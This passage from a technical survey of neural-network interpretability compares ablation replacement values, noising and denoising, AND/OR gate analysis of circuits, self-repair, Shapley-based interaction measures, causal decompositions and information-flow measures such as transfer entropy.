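For the median module, at least 89% of the loss under zero ablation came from the zeros rather than from missing information. The choice of method also affects which modules look important, since rankings by zero ablation and by matched prompts agree only moderately. Li and Janson regard matched prompts, where they exist, as the best of the earlier methods, but someone has to design them for each task, and they don't remove information that the two prompts share.

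The replacement value matters as much when an experimenter removes everything except a circuit. With circuits of 1,000 connections, optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual values did, 62% lower than means and 88% lower than resampled values. The amount of behaviour a circuit seems to explain therefore depends heavily on the values used in the rest of the network. Optimal constants contain no information about a particular prompt, but because they are trained on the task, they can contain information about the task as a whole, such as that the next word is a name.

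### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for copying a module's value from the corrupted run into the clean, or normal, run, and "denoising" for the reverse. Zero and mean ablation resemble noising because they also damage an intact run.

Suppose modules A and B both output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows how changing A alone affects the output. Changing B alone gives the same results.

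| System | Clean run | After noising A | Corrupted run | After denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Denoising one input at a time misses both inputs of an AND, because the other input is still 0. Noising one input at a time misses both inputs of an OR, because the other input keeps the output at 1. Both interventions detect both inputs of a sum.

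Neither detects XOR. Its clean and corrupted outputs differ only if exactly one of the two inputs differs between the runs. The other input is the same in both runs, so copying it from one run to the other changes nothing. On any single pair of prompts, XOR therefore looks as if it just copies the input that differs. Showing that both inputs matter takes several pairs with different corruptions.

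### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues, who described circuits as AND, OR and ADDER gates, also used this asymmetry to develop a method for finding these gates. They apply the method to the connections between each receiving component and its senders.

Two results follow from the definitions of the gates. The first, which generalises the table above, is that noising recovers all inputs of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, while denoising recovers all inputs of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates. The second concerns faithful and complete circuits. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output when the rest of the network is ablated, and complete if removing it from the network destroys the behaviour. The smallest faithful circuit contains every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit contains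 every input of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that computes

$$C = (A_1 \text{ AND } A_2) + (A_3 \text{ OR } A_4)$$

If all four inputs are 1, the output is 2. A₁, A₂ and A₃ alone still give 2, so these three are faithful. But removing them leaves only A₄, which gives 1, so they are not complete. Removing A₁, A₃ and A₄ brings the output to 0, although those three alone give only 1. A search that favors small, faithful circuits will therefore tend to discard backups, so the circuit it finds will look less redundant than the network is.

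The search method also affects which connections are found. ACDC, a widely used search algorithm, tests connections in sequence and removes those that seem unimportant. It removes the first input it tests of an OR gate, because the second maintains the output, and then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. Which input it keeps depends only on the order of testing. Edge attribution patching, a faster method, uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect with all other connections intact, so it misses both inputs.

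Chen and colleagues run both noising and denoising to recover every gate. They classify connections found only by noising as AND inputs, those found only by denoising as OR inputs, and those found by both as ADDER inputs. They tested this classification on GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the predictions about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. These results are some evidence for the classification because the test removed pairs of connections, whereas the classification relied on single changes.

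The combined method also found more complete circuits. Removing them damaged performance more than removing circuits of equal size found by noising alone. Its results also varied less between repeated searches, as expected if the variation came from arbitrary choices between OR inputs. However, its circuits were about as faithful as those from noising, which Chen and colleagues concede makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

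The gates matched earlier findings about the heads involved. AND gates mostly combined components with different functions. For example, an induction head required input from both a head that retrieves the preceding token and a head that detects repeated tokens. OR gates mostly combined components with the same function, such as several induction heads that send output to the same later head.

These classifications are still approximate. The method assumes that the noising and denoising circuits contain equal numbers of connections, and it misclassifies ADDER inputs if one circuit is much larger. The proportions also depend on the search algorithm. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of each type, while a method based on learned masks found mostly ADDER inputs. The results therefore do not establish what share of GPT-2's connections are redundant. The scheme also has no class for XOR.

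A map of gates also describes only one version of a network's weights. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the method to track circuits while fine-tuning two larger language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The important connections shifted even on tasks the models had already mastered, and they shifted more in attention layers than in MLP layers. In an arithmetic experiment on Mistral-7B, they trained only the 800 weight matrices that the initial circuit marked as important. This worked better than training all the matrices, but hardly better than training 800 chosen at random. Choosing matrices from the circuit found after an earlier fine-tuning run worked clearly better, which suggests that the initial map had gone out of date.

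### When later layers compensate

In an OR gate, the second input is active all along. Trained networks can also show what researchers call self-repair, where later modules change their output when an earlier one is removed. In GPT-2 small, ablating a head that copies the right name to the output causes a backup head to take over the copying.

To measure self-repair, one has to separate two effects of removing a module. The total effect is the change in the outcome when all later modules respond as they normally would. The direct effect is the change when every other module keeps its value from the normal run. For a module Z with replacement value *z′*, an outcome Y, and the other modules M with normal values *m*:

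$$TE = Y(do(Z=z')) - Y \qquad DE = Y(do(Z=z',\,M=m)) - Y$$

An ordinary ablation measures a module's total effect, which is smaller than its direct effect if later modules compensate. Mueller and colleagues call the total effect, apart from its sign, the indirect effect, because they consider how an input acts on the output through the module.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes two simple systems in which compensation is complete. In both, the output is *x* plus the output of a second module, and *x* is normally 1. In the first system, the second module outputs 0 when *x* is intact and 1 when *x* is missing. In the second system, it always outputs −*x*.

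| System | Normal output | Output after removing *x* | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Ablating *x* doesn't change the output in either case. In the first, *x* normally produces the whole output, but a backup takes over when it is removed. In the second, *x* never affects the output because the other module cancels its contribution.

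McGrath and colleagues looked for both patterns in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured the logit of the model's top answer relative to the average logit. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which a final step converts into logits, so applying this step to one layer's output alone approximates that layer's direct effect. To estimate the total effect, they replaced a layer's output with its values on 15 other prompts, because single replacements gave noisy results.

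For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because a missing layer can also disrupt later ones. When the researchers removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer was missing.

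In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of −1 would have a total effect of only about −0.3. The size of the compensation was also predictable from the removed layer's direct effect, which accounted for 92% of the variance across prompts at layer 23. At this layer, nearly all of the compensation came from weaker erasure by MLP layers rather than from another attention layer taking over. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act on the output through later layers.

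Earlier researchers suspected that networks learn self-repair from dropout, which forces them to work with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident and so reward robustness.

The experiment covered one model, one type of prompt and whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads and found self-repair in several model families, on text from across the training data. The repair was incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Part of it came from neurons that erased less, much like the MLP layers in Chinchilla. Another part needed no backup module. It came from the normalisation step before the output, which divides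 the running total by its overall size, so if removing a head shrinks that size by 5%, every remaining contribution grows by about 5%.

More recent evidence shows that neighbouring layers counteract each other even without an ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the running total in seven families of open-weight models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between the two layers' contributions, which is 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about −0.2.

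To test whether this was a response to the earlier layer, Patrawala and colleagues scaled that layer's contribution up and down. Doubling it strengthened the reversal. Removing it entirely replaced the reversal with support, meaning that the next layer added something in the direction of the missing contribution. This effect was strongest in the early layers. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the support may come from a separate self-repair mechanism. They did not repeat the Hydra experiment, so the 70% figure cannot be assumed to hold for these models. GPT-2 is one of the two families without systematic reversal between neighbouring layers, yet it has backup heads, so the reversal cannot explain all self-repair.

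### What a single ablation leaves undecided

If removing a module changes nothing, the module may be irrelevant, but it may also have a backup, or a later module may normally erase its contribution. Measuring the direct effect and recording how the other modules change helps distinguish these cases. In an OR gate, the other input doesn't change, while in a self-repairing network something downstream does. Denoising can reveal an input that noising missed. The test may also miss an effect because a matched prompt leaves the module's value unchanged, because accuracy stays the same even though the logits shift, or because positive and negative effects on different prompts average to zero.

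A large effect shows that the system depends on the module's output, at least for that replacement value and those inputs. It does not show that the module carries information specific to the behaviour, since spoofing or the loss of something general, such as the language of the text, can have the same result. It also does not show whether the module works alone. Starting from A = B = 1, removing either module lowers the output by 1 in both AND and sum. Only removing both distinguishes them, because the output then falls by 2 in sum but by 1 in AND. The interaction effect is the difference between the effect of removing both modules and the sum of their separate effects.

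## Removing modules in combination

Let *v(S)* be a system's performance when only the modules in the set *S* are intact and an experimenter has ablated the rest. Two modules give four values: *v(AB)* for the intact system, *v(A)* and *v(B)* for the system with one module left, and *v(none)* for the system with neither. The interaction effect of the pair is

$$m(AB) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{none})$$

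This effect is the gain from restoring both modules, minus the gains from restoring each one alone. Measured from the intact system, it is the loss from removing A plus the loss from removing B, minus the loss from removing both. The effect is positive if the separate losses overlap, for instance because removing either module alone already breaks the behaviour. It is negative if the loss from removing both is greater than the sum of the separate losses, as happens when each module can back up the other.

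### The same gate with two replacement values

Accuracy is a natural choice for *v* in the toy systems. Here accuracy means the share of inputs on which the ablated system gives the same output as the intact one, so *v(AB)* is always 1. The table gives the other values of *v* for each of two replacement values.

| System | *v(A)*, *v(B)*, *v(none)* with removed modules at 0 | Interaction effect | *v(A)*, *v(B)*, *v(none)* with removed modules at 1 | Interaction effect |
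|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | −0.25 |
| OR | 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | +0.25 |
| XOR | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sum | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Duplicate | 1, 1, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Copy | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

Removing one input of AND by setting it to 0 forces the output to 0, which is correct in three of the four rows of the truth table. Removing the other input as well doesn't change the output. With OR, setting B to 0 leaves a copy of A, which is also correct in three rows, but removing both inputs leaves a constant 0, which is correct in only one. If removed inputs are set to 1 instead, removing the second input reduces accuracy for AND but not for OR, because a single 1 already forces OR to output 1.

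The sign of an interaction effect therefore depends on both the gate and the replacement value. Under different replacement values, the same two modules can be correctly described as depending on each other or as backing each other up. Even the duplicate system, in which the two modules are identical, has a positive effect when removed modules output 1. Anyone claiming that two modules act jointly should state the replacement value, and the claim is stronger if it holds for several values, as it does for XOR.

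The choice is less arbitrary if each ablation uses the constants that reduce accuracy the least, an approach similar to Li and Janson's optimal ablation. AND and OR then both have an effect of +0.25, which makes sense because the two gates differ only in which value is called 0. Duplicate has an effect of −0.5.

The sum system shows that the interaction effect also depends on which outcome *v* measures. The system only adds its modules' outputs. If *v* is the sum itself, A and B both start at 1, and removed modules are set to 0, the interaction effect is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If *v* is accuracy, the effect is +0.25, because an exact answer requires both terms to be right. Scoring a language model by whether its whole answer is correct can create interactions in the same way.

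### The interaction inside a single ablation

Noising and denoising gave different results for AND and OR, and the difference is an interaction effect. Suppose module M is one attention head and module R is everything else that carries the prompt forward. A module is now "intact" if it has its value from the clean prompt and "removed" if it has its value from the corrupted one. Noising M lowers *v* by *v(MR)* − *v(R)*, and denoising M raises it by *v(M)* − *v(none)*. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the interaction effect, *m(MR)*.

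Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive this result for transformers and show what determines the size of the effect. If the change of prompt moves M's output by δ_M and the rest by δ_R, then

$$m(MR) = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_R$$

where $\bar H$ is the average second derivative of the outcome with respect to the activity that both feed into. The effect disappears if the later layers simply add the two contributions, and it tends to be small if the two prompts are nearly the same.

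Their measurements fit this. On a task where the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, noising and denoising gave almost identical rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when the prompts differed more. In GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. A ranking of heads by single ablations can therefore depend mostly on whether the test uses noising or denoising.

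The sign of the interaction helped show what a head does. GPT-2's backup heads have small noising effects because a negative interaction cancels much of their contribution. Heads that detect repeated or preceding tokens have almost no denoising effect because they matter only while other heads are active.

Researchers test methods for finding circuits on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, but most of these transformers lack such interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found no interactions above their numerical threshold in 99. A method that performs well on these networks may still fail where modules interact.

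### More than two modules

For larger sets, one subtracts everything that the smaller subsets already account for. The general formula is a Möbius inversion, a standard way of recovering individual terms from their running totals:

$$m(T) = \sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R) \qquad\text{so that}\qquad v(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} m(T)$$

Here |T| is the number of modules in T. For three modules, the left-hand formula becomes

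$$m(ABC) = v(ABC) - v(AB) - v(AC) - v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) - v(\text{none})$$

In the right-hand formula, performance is the sum of the effects of all subsets of the intact modules, including the baseline *m(none)* = *v(none)*.

Suppose Y is 1 if at least two of three modules output 1. All three start at 1, removing a module sets it to 0, and *v* is the output. Each single module has an effect of 0, each of the three pairs has an effect of 1, and the triple has an effect of 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2. These effects sum to 3 − 2 = 1, the intact output. The −2 corrects for the three pairs, each of which is enough on its own to make Y equal 1. It does not mean that the three modules hinder one another.

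The interaction of A and B here depends on whether C is removed or intact, so two researchers who both report it may disagree. If C is removed, A and B are both needed and their interaction effect is +1, but if C is intact, either is enough and the effect is −1. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the intact network as the baseline, as most ablation studies do, while the formula above uses the fully ablated one.

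They also report a case in GPT-2 small where removing more modules does less harm. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit for indirect object identification lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 4.7 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads evidently reduce that preference once the circuit is gone.

### Averaging over coalitions

Since a module's contribution depends on which others are present, one can average it over all possible sets of others, called coalitions. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, does this for *n* modules:

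$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup i) - v(S)\big]$$

The weights correspond to restoring the modules one by one in random order and recording how much performance changes when module *i* is restored. The values of all modules add up to *v(all)* − *v(none)*. They split each interaction effect in the Möbius formula equally among the modules involved.

That split loses the distinction between AND and OR. Starting from A = B = 1 with removed modules at 0, both inputs of both gates have a Shapley value of 1/2. The Shapley interaction index restores the distinction by averaging a pair's interaction effect instead:

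$$\phi_{AB} = \sum_{S\not\ni A,B}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup AB) - v(S\cup A) - v(S\cup B) + v(S)\big]$$

For AND it is +1, and for OR it is −1. With three modules, the averaging can also hide interactions between pairs. The table compares a system in which each module adds 1/3 to the output with the two three-module rules from earlier. Under the first rule, Y is 1 if at least two modules output 1, and under the second, Y is 1 if an odd number do.

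| | Each adds 1/3 | At least two | Odd number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* with one, two and three modules intact | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Shapley value of each module | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Pair's interaction effect, third module removed | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Pair's interaction effect, third module intact | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Shapley interaction index of each pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-way effect *m(ABC)* | 0 | −2 | +4 |

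The three systems have identical Shapley values and pairwise indices. The first has no interactions, while in the other two the effect of any pair depends entirely on the third module. An analysis that stops at pairs can therefore make modules look independent when each one's role depends on the others. The only way to detect this dependence is to examine higher-order interactions or the unaveraged effects.

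### A network that plays Space Invaders

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) used Shapley values to test how much single ablations miss. It studied a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders, with wiring and weights both selected by an evolutionary algorithm. The network receives 12 numbers summarising two frames of the game and outputs one of six actions. Its average score is 337, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person.

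Fakhar and Hilgetag first silenced each neuron and cut each connection, one at a time. Silencing neuron 0, which disabled all 11 of its connections, hardly changed the score. But cutting only one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network.

They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the modules. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons, and most of its importance came from the loop. A connection to neuron 0 from input neuron −4 had seemed unimportant in single ablations but had a large negative Shapley value. This connection and the loop also had the strongest positive interaction of any pair of connections, as measured by the Shapley index.

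The mechanism turned out to be simple. Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, the neuron becomes overactive, and the player stands still and gets shot. Without the input, there is nothing to inhibit, so the loop is unnecessary. In simplified form, with 1 for normal play and 0 for freezing:

| Intact connections | Performance |
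|---|---|
| Loop and input | 1 |
| Loop only | 1 |
| Input only | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

The interaction effect is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1, and the Shapley values are +1/2 for the loop and −1/2 for the input, with the same signs as in the experiment. Neuroscientists have seen this pattern in animals and patients, where a second brain lesion sometimes reverses the damage from a first. The example also shows that a positive interaction effect doesn't prove joint production, because the network plays just as well without the pair as with it, and the loop only cancels the effect of the input.

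Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single ablations give biased results. That seems right for the connection from −4, whose role becomes visible only in combination with other removals. It is less clear for neuron 0, because removing it from the intact network does almost no harm, and its top rank comes from averaging over networks that have lost other parts. An engineer who wants to prune one neuron needs the single-ablation ranking, which measures the effect of removing that neuron alone.

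The ablations that lowered the score most also changed the correlations between neurons most. This agreement could have made the single-ablation ranking look more reliable than it was, but neither measure matched the Shapley values. The pairwise results are less certain, since they come from 100 orderings instead of 1,000, and Fakhar and Hilgetag concede that their cut-off for a notable interaction was arbitrary.

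### Splitting a causal effect into parts

An interaction effect near zero can mean that two modules do not interact, but it can also mean that they partly back each other up and partly depend on each other. Jansma proposes a decomposition that keeps these apart. It starts from the maximum average causal effect of a set of modules, which is the largest difference an experimenter can make to the average of Y by setting those modules:

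$$M(S) = \max_{x,x'}\Big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S=x)] - \mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S=x')]\Big)$$

The formula compares the best and worst settings, so it doesn't require choosing a replacement value. The drawback is that *M* measures how much control a set has over Y but not which setting has which effect.

Redundant control is then the smaller of the two modules' effects, on the reasoning that both can achieve at least that much. Möbius inversion gives the rest, which for two modules amounts to subtraction:

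$$\begin{aligned}\text{redundant} &= \min\big(M(A),\,M(B)\big)\\ \text{unique to A} &= M(A) - \text{redundant}\\ \text{joint} &= M(AB) - \text{redundant} - \text{unique to A} - \text{unique to B}\end{aligned}$$

Jansma calls the last part synergistic causal power. It measures control over Y in Y's units, not information in bits. With more modules, the inversion runs over groups of modules as well as single ones, and Jansma proves that no part can be negative.

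Each gate's results depend on *p*, the probability that each input is 1. In OR, setting A to 1 instead of 0 changes the output only if B is 0, so *M(A)* = 1 − *p*. In AND, it changes the output only if B is 1, so *M(A)* = *p*. In XOR, *M(A)* = |1 − 2*p*|. Setting both inputs fully determines the output in all three gates, so *M(AB)* = 1.

| Gate | *p* = 0.1: redundant, joint | *p* = 0.5: redundant, joint | *p* = 0.9: redundant, joint |
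|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| OR | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| XOR | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 |

In copy, all control is unique to A whatever the value of *p*. For the other gates, the type of control depends on how often the inputs are 1. If OR's inputs are rarely 1, switching either one on almost always changes the output, so control is mostly redundant. If they are usually 1, turning the output off requires setting both to 0. The decomposition does not require choosing a replacement value, but its results depend on how the other modules normally behave.

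Subtracting the formulas gives *M(AB)* − *M(A)* − *M(B)* = joint − redundant. An interaction effect measured with *M* is therefore the difference between the joint and redundant parts. For AND and OR at *p* = 0.5, these parts are equal, so the interaction effect is zero.

The sum system shows a weakness of the minimum rule, which treats equal amounts of control as the same control. Each module can change the output by 1 and both together can change it by 2, so the redundant and joint parts are both 1, even though the modules neither back each other up nor depend on each other. Jansma acknowledges that the rule is deliberately simple and that critics have objected to its counterpart for information. The method also works with other definitions of redundancy.

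In a more realistic case, Jansma applied the method to a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to rate text as positive or negative. The modules here are words in the input rather than parts of the network. Jansma appended one or both words of a two-word phrase to 25 opening phrases, such as "this movie is" and "the hotel room was", and measured the change in the model's positivity logit. Because these changes can be positive or negative, Jansma redefined the redundant part as the largest effect, including its sign, that each word can produce.

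| Phrase | Main result across the 25 openings |
|---|---|
| "horribly bad" | strong negative redundant effect |
| "really bad" | strong negative effect unique to "bad" |
| "not bad" | strong positive joint effect, along with a negative redundant one |

Suppose that in "not bad", "not" alone changes the logit by −2, "bad" alone by −3 and the whole phrase by +2. The redundant part is then −2, the part unique to "bad" is −1, and the joint part must be +5 for the total to be +2. Jansma shows the actual values only as box plots. The results match a reader's intuition about the phrases, but they aren't a test, because the three phrases were chosen to illustrate the three categories.

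### Can observation be enough?

Jansma developed this method partly in answer to Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, who measure causality without any intervention. Their method, SURD, starts from the uncertainty about a variable's future and asks how much of it the past of the observed variables removes:

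$$H(Y_{future}) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique} + \text{synergistic} + \text{leak}$$

Redundant information comes equally from several variables, unique information comes from only one, and synergistic information is available only from several together. The leak is the uncertainty that remains after observing all the measured variables, which the paper attributes to unobserved causes. The paper argues that an increase in information about the future is a measure of causality, because such information can only come from the past.

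Their case against relying on interventions is largely practical. Interventions require repeated experiments, may be unethical in brains or the climate, and are impossible on past systems such as the 2008 stock market. An intervention may also force the system out of its natural state and so change what it was meant to measure. They tested SURD on 17 systems, including turbulent flows, predators and prey, and combinations that work like logic gates. By their own scoring, SURD identified the dependencies correctly in all 17. The best of four older methods did so in 14, in some cases with reservations.

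Jansma mainly objects that observational data cannot determine what an intervention would do. In the variant of copy where one coin toss sets both modules, SURD classifies the whole bit as redundant causality from A and B, while Jansma's method finds that all control is unique to A. More data would not change SURD's result, since A and B never differ.

Another objection is that SURD has no term for redundancy between a single variable and a pair, as when C always equals A XOR B, so that C alone and the pair AB carry the same information. For three variables, SURD has 11 terms, while the full set of combinations has 18. Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues regard the smaller number as an advantage because it keeps the method usable with many variables. Jansma replies that the larger number reflects the number of ways to share control, and that omitting some of them while forcing the rest to add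 up to the total mixes different kinds of influence.

In *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery*, Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán (2025) present a later version of SURD that computes the parts separately for each state of the variables. In AND, the output is certain when A is 0 and depends entirely on B when A is 1, and an average over both states mixes these two situations. The later version avoids that problem, but it does not settle the dispute because it still relies on observation alone. Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán repeat the argument that interventions may disturb a system's natural behaviour.

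Jansma has the stronger position for neural networks. Rerunning a network with one value changed takes little compute and harms nobody, so most of the practical objections do not apply. The concern about unnatural states still does, because it is the same problem as spoofing in ablations. Observation is more attractive where a rerun is impossible, for example when only the log of a conversation between agents survives.

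### The cost of trying every combination

With *n* modules there are 2ⁿ sets to test. Ten modules need 1,024 ablations, which is easy, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would need about 2 × 10⁴³. Sampling the sets, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did, makes it feasible to estimate averages such as Shapley values. Finding which particular combinations matter requires a further assumption.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few interactions are large and that these involve few elements. They rewrite *v* as a sum of patterns, a Fourier transform for on-off variables:

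$$v(S) = \sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

Adding or removing a member of T flips the sign of T's pattern, so the pattern for a pair is an XOR. *F* for a pair is one quarter of the pair's interaction effect, averaged over all coalitions. The Möbius formula would work as well in theory, but it amplifies measurement error because an effect for five modules adds and subtracts 32 measurements at full weight, while each *F* is an average.

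SPEX chooses its ablations so that the unknown coefficients fall into a limited number of bins, and the measurements give only the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins will contain just one large coefficient. To identify that coefficient, SPEX repeats the measurements with some elements switched between intact and removed. If switching element 3 changes the sign of the bin's value, element 3 belongs to that coefficient's set. Testing each of the *n* elements separately would take *n* repetitions, but an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy line, reduces the number to a small multiple of log *n*.

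For 100 elements, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of them, although there are about 75 million possible sets of five. Kang and colleagues applied it to the words and sentences in a prompt. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it identifies the double negative "never fails", while methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the model's output up to 20% more accurately than such methods.

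*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that large interactions contain smaller ones that matter. The assumption held for more than 80% of the subsets checked in two tasks, one on film reviews and one on image captions. The method runs the model on random ablations, trains decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees, which are good at building large combinations from small ones.

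That assumption excludes the purest joint effects. In XOR, the pair has a large coefficient and the single inputs have none, so there is no smaller effect to build on. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the trees do poorly when large interactions occur without smaller ones. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also use trees but can use the trees' remaining errors to correct the result. They report lower error than ProxySPEX with both few and many runs.

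Butler and colleagues also applied their method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three groups of 96 heads, each spanning three neighbouring layers, at the beginning, middle and end of the network. In each group they ablated 5,000 random sets of heads, setting their outputs to zero and scaling up the remaining heads to compensate, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. Testing one group took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

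They then used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. In every layer group and at every level of pruning, these models were more accurate than both models pruned by scoring each head separately and the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the fitted function in the deeper layers.

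The pruning result is good evidence that the interactions are real, because it comes from questions not used in the fit. It is less certain how well they describe the intact model, because a random set leaves out half of the 96 heads on average, so the interactions were measured in a heavily damaged network. Using accuracy as the measure can also produce interactions between contributions that only add, as in the sum system, and zeros are the replacement value most prone to spoofing. The design cannot detect interactions between early and late heads, such as those between the two steps of an induction head, because each experiment ablated heads in only three neighbouring layers.

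## Tracing information from module to module

Ablations show which modules a behaviour depends on, but not what information passes between them. For example, removing either attention head in an induction circuit stops the copying, but this alone doesn't show that the second head uses information the first wrote about the preceding token. Measures of information flow address this by assigning a number of bits to each pair of modules or each connection. Some need only observations of the running system, while others require interventions. They also differ in whether they track information about one chosen variable or any influence.

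### Transfer entropy

A simple way to look for transfer from module A to module B is to compute the mutual information between A's present state and B's next state. This can mislead if both modules follow the same pattern. Suppose A and B both alternate between 0 and 1, and a single coin toss sets both starting states. A's present state then carries 1 bit about B's next state, but so does B's own present state, and nothing needs to pass between them.

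Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed counting only what A adds to B's own past. The result is the transfer entropy:

$$T_{A\to B} = I\big(B_{t+1};A_t\,\big|\,B_t^{(k)}\big) = \sum p\big(b_{t+1},b_t^{(k)},a_t\big)\,\log_2\frac{p\big(b_{t+1}\mid b_t^{(k)},a_t\big)}{p\big(b_{t+1}\mid b_t^{(k)}\big)}$$

Here $B_t^{(k)}$ is B's last *k* states, including the present one. The numerator is the probability of B's next state given B's past and A's state, and the denominator is its probability given B's past alone. For the two alternating modules, both are 1, so the transfer entropy is 0. If A instead tosses a new coin at every step and B copies the result one step later, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1/2, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit. From B to A it is 0, because B's state doesn't help predict A's next toss.

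Schreiber tested transfer entropy on simulated chains in which each unit influenced only the next one. Transfer entropy against the direction of influence was consistent with zero at every coupling strength. At one strength the chain settled into an alternating pattern, and the mutual information between neighbours was 1 bit although they exchanged no information. In recordings of a sleeping patient, transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing than the other way round. Schreiber notes that both could have been responding to a common trigger. Researchers can condition on a trigger they have measured, but an unmeasured one can still create apparent transfer.

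### Interventional information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare their approach to tracing water by adding dye to a river. Their measure replaces observed probabilities with probabilities under intervention. For a module A, a target Y and a set S of other modules that the experimenter also sets, it is

$$I(A\to Y\mid do(S)) = \sum_{s}p(s)\sum_{a}p(a\mid do(s))\sum_{y}p(y\mid do(a,s))\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid do(a,s))}{\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid do(s))\,p(y\mid do(a',s))}$$

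The fraction compares Y's distribution after setting A to one value with the average of such distributions over all the values A would take. If setting A makes no difference to Y, the two distributions are equal and the flow is zero.

In one of their examples, two modules are always in opposite states and swap at every step, so an observer sees (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and so on. This sequence results whether each module copies the other's last state or inverts its own. Transfer entropy is 0 in both cases because each module's past already predicts its future. The interventional flow from one module to the other, with the receiver's own past held fixed, is 1 bit if they copy each other and 0 if each inverts its own state.

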